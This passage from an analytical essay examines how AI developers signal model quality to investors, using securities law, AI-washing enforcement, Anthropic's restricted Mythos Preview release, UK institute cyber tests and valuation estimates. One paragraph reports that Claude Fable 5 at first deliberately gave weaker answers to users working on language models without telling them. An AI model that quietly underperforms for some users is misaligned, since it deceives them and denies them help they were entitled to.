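| Extra computing | None | About 72 times | Often under 7% |
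| What must the investor trust? | The developer | The proof software | The chipmaker and whoever holds the machine |

### Liability for a false prospectus

A company's claim about itself is credible only if making it falsely would be expensive, and US law ensures this for some claims. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a registered offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks have a reason to check the company's claims.

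Consider the cheap channel from the discussion of demonstrations, with *G* = 6 and *c* = 0.5. Without a penalty, a false claim fails to pay only if *q* is above about 0.92. A penalty of 6 lowers that threshold to

(6 − 0.5)/(6 + 6) ≈ 0.46.

If the penalty always equals the gain, the threshold stays below one half, whatever the size of the offering. The law could therefore solve the earlier problem that a larger funding round required a much more reliable test.

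Section 11 alone does less than this, because it compensates buyers. If the company pays back what they overpaid, it loses only its gain from the false claim, so *F* = 0 and the threshold is 0.92. The threshold falls to 0.46 only if the company suffers a further loss of 6 through fines, legal costs, prison sentences for its executives or investors' refusal to trust it again.

Courts also distinguish facts from opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Courts also usually dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts. A company that wrote "we believe our models lead the world" would run little legal risk, whereas a false test score or customer count could be grounds for a lawsuit. The law therefore gives the most support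 to specific factual claims, like that of Grossman's diamond seller, and little to claims like the ulcer doctor's.

### What Anthropic's prospectus lets investors check

Anthropic's October prospectus makes many checkable claims. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers paid the company at least $1 million a year and 250 paid at least $10 million. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5% to 7% came from customers who broke its rules, and some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation. If so, the fees that competitors pay while copying a released model offset some of the harm to its developer.

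The prospectus is less useful on the quality of future models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus discusses problems with data retention in Claude Fable. Companies have a legal reason to warn broadly, since a buyer who was warned has a weaker case against them. Investors therefore learn little from a general warning that rivals may build better models, because a strong developer would include it too.

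Investors also need to know whether a developer will hold back models that it could sell. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position as a willingness to bring in outside evaluators on its own, but to slow development only if the whole industry did. A buyer of the shares could infer that long voluntary delays were unlikely while competitors kept going. However, this was a statement of intent, which a company can honestly change after the sale. Congress has given many companies' forecasts some protection from private lawsuits, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings. A company going public therefore has another reason to keep predictions about its next model vague.

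### Enforcement against false AI claims

Private companies do not publish a prospectus when they raise money, but federal law still forbids them to deceive investors. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

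Other penalties have been small. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how much human help its AI needed to take drive-through orders, but imposed no fine. These cases concerned companies' claims about their use of AI. It would be much harder to prove that a laboratory had falsely claimed its secret model was the best in the world.

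*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) gives a rough indication of how often regulators catch such claims. It cites estimates that in about 11% of quarterly observations for US public companies, and 12% to 15% for Chinese ones, companies' statements about AI run well ahead of their investment in it. In the paper's own sample of 88,412 quarterly observations of Chinese listed companies from 2019 to 2025, regulators had confirmed violations in 1,247, or 1.4%. If the Chinese estimates apply to this sample, regulators caught about one case in ten.

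With *q* at 0.1, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 49, about eight times the gain, to make a false claim unprofitable. This comparison probably makes enforcement look worse than it is, since a company can talk more than it invests without breaking the law, and a famous AI developer attracts more scrutiny than an ordinary manufacturer. Wen and Guo also describe companies that word their annual reports carefully but exaggerate in promotional videos and on social media. An investor who hears a bold claim at a launch can ask the developer to include it as a warranty in the share-purchase agreement. A refusal would give the investor useful information at little expense.

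### Regulation FD

Once a developer lists its shares, it can no longer freely choose which investors hear about an internal model first. Under Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a listed company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to fund managers, analysts or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must tell the public at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly. The rule does not apply to private companies, so SSI could give Nvidia "rare access" to its research without telling anyone else.

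A listed developer can still show its work to investors who agree to keep it confidential, but insider-trading law generally bars them from trading until the information is public. This makes private demonstrations much less useful for attracting stock-market buyers. The developer has more freedom with customers and suppliers, because the disclosure rule generally does not cover what a company tells them in the ordinary course of business. Amazon and Google are shareholders of Anthropic as well as customers and suppliers, so Anthropic needs confidentiality agreements with them before showing them what an unreleased model can do.

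## Whether selective access can stand in for a release

In April 2026, seven months before its stock-market listing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use a model it would not sell to the public. These organisations could try it on their own work for weeks, so they learned much more than they would have from a demonstration. But Anthropic chose them, and several already owned part of the company. Everyone else had to judge the model from what Anthropic, its partners and a government laboratory published.

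### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it was restricting access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. Graham also said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

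The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven joined Anthropic at the launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what it charged for Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model.

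Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, compared with about 500 for Opus 4.6. Without knowing how much computing each search used, an investor cannot tell how much of that difference came from a better model. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing its tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first model card for a model it was not selling.

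A software flaw, like a mathematical proof, is hard to find but fairly easy for experts to confirm, in this case the software's maintainers. But they must keep the flaw secret until they fix it, so outsiders can check the claim only later. Until then, an AI developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to each report, like the commitments to model weights described earlier, and reveal the report after the repair.

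Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2. It gives no figure for false alarms, although Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes more effort than finding them. The company also extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### The UK institute's tests

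The best public evidence about Mythos Preview came from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute chose the tasks and compared the model with others. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test separate skills, so the institute also used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that must be completed in sequence. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

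Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about 10% of the time. Its lead in average steps is therefore better evidence of progress than the three complete runs.

The institute gave Mythos Preview access to a simulated network and told it what to do. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computing part. But its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have improved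 them further.

The tests made it much harder for Anthropic to exaggerate the model's security skills. They are weaker evidence of its value to a bank or a law firm, although Anthropic attributes those skills to a general strength in coding. The results were public by April 15, eight days after the announcement, so outside investors could use them without being partners. Much of what those investors learned about Mythos Preview came from the tests rather than from the partners' access.

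### General release with safeguards

On May 28, Anthropic said it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. Five days later, it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards this would require and knew of no other developer that had. About two months after the April announcement, it released such a model with safeguards. The public version was Claude Fable 5, and vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5.

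The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models under export controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small vetted group. The suspension exposed partners that had rebuilt their security work around Mythos to a business risk they could not have found by testing the model.

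Safeguards also limit what outsiders can learn from a release. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker answers to users it detected working on language models, without telling them. After complaints, Anthropic began to disclose when this happened, but the model still did not use its latest abilities to help AI researchers. Anyone who tested Fable 5's skill at AI research in its first days might have badly underestimated it, as people who tested GPT-5 through its router did. For investors betting on AI that improves AI, AI research was probably the most important skill to measure.

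Investors and partners could consult the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a developer writes its own card and chooses what to emphasise. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card reported that some safety results had worsened, but beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis found similar problems in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

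### How much of the valuation came from Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported on April 15 that investors had offered to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion or more. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $350 billion, excluding the new money. It had so far resisted the new offers, but in late May it sold shares at a valuation of $965 billion.

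The April offers came soon after the Mythos announcement, but Anthropic's revenue had also risen steeply. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026) puts the run rate at $14 billion in February, $19 billion to $20 billion in March and $30 billion in early April. Mythos Preview can account for almost none of that growth, because even if the partners had paid for all $100 million of their credits, that would have been about 0.3% of the April run rate.

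Revenue growth alone could account for the offers. In February, investors valued the company at about 27 times its run-rate revenue, including the new money. Applying that multiple to April's run-rate revenue gives $814 billion, slightly more than the reported offers. Excluding the new money, the February multiple is 25 and the April value is $750 billion, which leaves $50 billion of the offers to be explained by Mythos and any other favorable news.

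But investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows, because its growth rate becomes harder to sustain. By late May the multiple had fallen below 21. Without Mythos, it might have fallen to 21 by April. Anthropic would then have been worth $630 billion, and the model could account for up to $170 billion of the offers. On these assumptions, Mythos contributed between nothing and about a fifth of the $800 billion.

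Bloomberg's sources did not say why investors made the offers, or whether they made them before April 7. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March, so some investors may have considered it before the announcement. Revenue and Mythos could also have influenced investors in combination. In Peterson's model of Anthropic's valuation, current sales matter mainly as a clue to future growth. Investors who saw sales double in two months may have found it easier to believe that a much better model would sell.

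Waiting let Anthropic give up a smaller stake for the $65 billion it raised in May, 6.7% at a valuation of $965 billion instead of 8.1% at $800 billion. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) lists Mythos among several reasons for the company's momentum, along with a surge in consumer users and the spread of Claude Code in business. The May investors also knew that the public would probably be able to test a Mythos-class model within weeks, so their decision is poor evidence that selective access can replace a release.

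### What partners could learn that others could not

At least four of the eleven launch partners had a financial interest in Anthropic's valuation. Google owned 14% of the company, and Amazon had invested an estimated $8 billion, according to The Next Web. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. JPMorgan Chase was in early talks about helping Anthropic sell shares to the public, and Broadcom was involved in supplying Anthropic's computing capacity.

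These companies could measure how often Mythos Preview was wrong about their own code and what each useful result cost. If the initial 50 or so partners had shared the credits equally, each would have had $2 million. An attempt using 100 million tokens, the limit the UK institute set, would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at Anthropic's prices, depending on the mix of input and output. Each partner could therefore have afforded at least 160 attempts, compared with the institute's ten.

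A partner that discovers an exaggeration may have little reason to publicise it. It might lose access or credits, and if it owns shares, it might lower their value. Suppose that each partner has a 90% chance of noticing that the developer has exaggerated, and a 2% chance of saying so publicly if it does. The partner's own *q*, its chance of catching a false claim, is 0.9. The chance that at least one of 50 partners exposes the claim publicly is

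1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60.

That is below the two thirds needed in the earlier release example. With 200 partners, the figure rises to about 0.97 if they decide independently. They may not, since they joined the same programme and could all be bound by similar confidentiality terms.

| | Partners | Outside investors | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on their own work | From April | From the general release | From the general release |
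| Error rates before that release | Their own measurements | Whatever partners disclosed | Whatever partners disclosed |
| UK institute's scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abilities blocked by safeguards | Their own tests, if Anthropic allowed the use | Reports from partners and testers | Reports from partners and testers |
| Anthropic's private accounts in May | Only if they were also investors | What the company showed them | No |

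Only the companies that were both partners and investors could combine detailed knowledge of the model with a view of Anthropic's finances. An outside investor might try to infer what these companies knew from whether they bought more shares. The May round offered little evidence, because the large cloud companies had promised their $15 billion earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon. They might have paid it whatever they thought of Mythos Preview.

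### Restraint and capability

The Next Web describes Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview publicly as a "credibility marker" for investors. Investors could infer from the decision that Anthropic was careful, that its model was unusually strong, or both, but these conclusions need different evidence.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Some have what the paper calls installment costs, which the sender bears over time instead of at once. The paper's example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. The paper argues that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by accepting the loss of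 future revenue. It says OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's risks did less for that company's reputation for caution, because the launch of ChatGPT had already set off a race. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper was published.

The argument concerns Anthropic's intentions, and it doesn't follow that a model is good because its developer held it back. An example with invented numbers suggests the opposite. Suppose a reputation for strength is worth 6, and a strong model would earn another 4 in sales. A strong developer gets 10 if it releases its model, but only 6 if it holds the model back, even if everyone believes the model is strong. A weak developer would get only 1 from a release, because users would soon see that its model was weak. It could get 6 instead by holding the model back and claiming it was too dangerous to sell. If investors took secrecy as proof of strength, the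 weak developer would have more reason to be secretive.

Withholding a model can signal restraint once outsiders know that the model is strong. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one have equally good models, and each would lose 4 in sales by waiting. A reputation for care is worth 2 to either, and the careful developer also values avoiding harm at 3. The careful developer waits, because 5 is more than 4, while the careless one releases. If each would lose only 1 in sales by waiting, both wait, and outsiders can't tell which one is careful.

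Mythos Preview fits the second example better than the first, because the UK institute's tests had independently shown that the model was strong. The restriction was easy to copy. On April 14, OpenAI announced that it would offer a security-specialised version of GPT-5.4 to vetted users only. In the institute's network simulation, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 had completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6, and far fewer than Mythos Preview. The specialised version may have been much better, but investors could not have learned that from OpenAI's decision to restrict it.

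### Commercial reasons to hold back a model

How much Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on what it gained. The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) identifies three commercial advantages of staggered releases. The first is protection from distillation, because competitors cannot train on a model's outputs without access to it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* similarly argues that leading developers have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that makers of open models, mostly Chinese, then copy and turn into commodities. A developer that fears copying may therefore hold back a model even if it is not especially careful about safety.

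Developers also have too little computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic had begun to limit how much customers could use Claude, and the high price of Mythos Preview suggests that it was expensive to run. If serving the model widely would have meant taking capacity from other products, Anthropic lost few sales by restricting access.

The last advantage The Economist lists concerns companies such as Cursor, whose programming tool lets customers switch between developers' models. If Cursor cannot access a model, some of its customers may move to the developer's own product, such as Claude Code. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* goes further and suggests that developers could keep their best models to build products that nobody else can match. It adds that doing so would probably destroy their revenue from selling access to other software companies.

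A two-month wait was too short for Anthropic to gain most of the benefits of keeping the model from rivals and app makers. If competitors were six to 18 months behind in April, as Graham estimated, the wait also used up between a ninth and a third of the time in which Anthropic could sell something they could not.

The shortage of computing power is a stronger alternative explanation. Between April and late May, Anthropic signed new computing agreements, including its deal with SpaceX, and the general release followed within weeks. Either the new capacity or the new safeguards could have made the release possible. But a shortage does not explain why partners had to meet security requirements, when Anthropic could have charged more or kept a waiting list. It also does not explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after it began selling Fable 5 to everyone. The risk of misuse was probably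 at least part of the reason for limiting access.

The delay may also have attracted staff and customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), says that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in those practices as a result. It also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. In CSET's terms, waiting for Mythos was therefore partly a reducible cost, which a sender bears first and can later recover. If waiting helps a developer recruit, a careless developer also has a reason to wait.

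### Critics and the GPT-2 precedent

According to Fortune (2026), some analysts dismissed the limited releases as marketing, though most accepted that the danger from AI's hacking skills was real. The Economist reports that an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join Project Glasswing. The US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the largest American banks to discuss the risks. These reactions gave Anthropic a lot of publicity, but they give an investor little evidence about the model, since most of the people involved had only read about it.

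Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses Anthropic of a "scare, hype, release" routine. He points out that the company's valuation jumped after the warnings, and that two months later anyone could buy access to a model that had supposedly been too dangerous. He adds that companies had by then begun to limit their AI spending, which would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to broaden its market.

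He finds the same routine in the history of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. In August, two graduate students published their own copy, which they said took about $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported finding no strong evidence of misuse.

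GPT-2 also shows that a developer can attract investment while withholding a model. Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2. However, Microsoft could negotiate private access to OpenAI's work, and it was investing in a long partnership with a potential cloud customer. The warnings about GPT-2 may not have influenced its decision.

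Marcus is right that Anthropic benefited from the alarm and that its account of the safeguards changed quickly. But his comparison with GPT-2 works less well for the model's abilities. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, no government laboratory had shown that it could do something no earlier model could. The UK institute showed this for Mythos Preview within days, and software makers could check thousands of reported flaws for themselves. The Economist's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026) also recalls GPT-2 but allows that Amodei might be right this time.

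The absence of a disaster after the June release also does not show whether the early warning was accurate. Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, and partners had spent two months repairing software before the public could use Fable 5. If those measures worked, even an accurate warning would look exaggerated afterwards. An investor who wants to know whether the model was strong should therefore give more weight to the institute's tests than to what happened after the release.

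### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic disclosed two further delays, which much of the news coverage conflated. Anthropic had not yet built its next model, and had postponed pretraining it by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also delayed the release of models it already had. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported this pause for CNN.

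Investors cannot judge the next model's quality from the training delay, because Anthropic has not trained the model. The delay could be evidence of restraint, but only if Anthropic gives up a lot by delaying. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since smaller-scale research continues. If that estimate is right, a much less careful company could have accepted the same delay.

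The release pause probably costs more, since Anthropic cannot sell the models to the public while it lasts. Amodei called such delays "costly", and as the head of a listed company by then, he had more to lose from a misleading statement. But Anthropic published no estimate of the lost revenue, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how good the withheld models are or when the company would otherwise have released them. They may learn more from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which now have access to Anthropic's models similar to its employees' access, if these evaluators can publish their findings.

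Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They finished 15.86% higher, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*). If the shares normally moved in line with that index, the abnormal return was about 14.4%.

The 14.4% rise is not enough to conclude that investors rewarded the company for waiting. Anthropic's shares had traded for only seven days, too few to establish how they usually moved. They had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before and then gained almost 11% on the Friday before the essay appeared. If unexplained movements of 8% a day were typical for such a new share, the rise would have a t-statistic of only 1.8.

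Over the weekend, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break modern encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) cites a New York Post report that investors were expecting an announcement about such a discovery. Investors may therefore have bought the shares because they believed a rumour about an unreleased capability that nobody outside the company could test.

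On December 3 the shares reached $123.18, a new high. By then, US agencies had said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). If the shares had risen only because investors expected Anthropic to break existing encryption, that statement should have lowered the price. But investors may have cared more about what the research implied about Anthropic's models than about any immediate threat. The company had also published its proof on the invariant subspace problem the day before.
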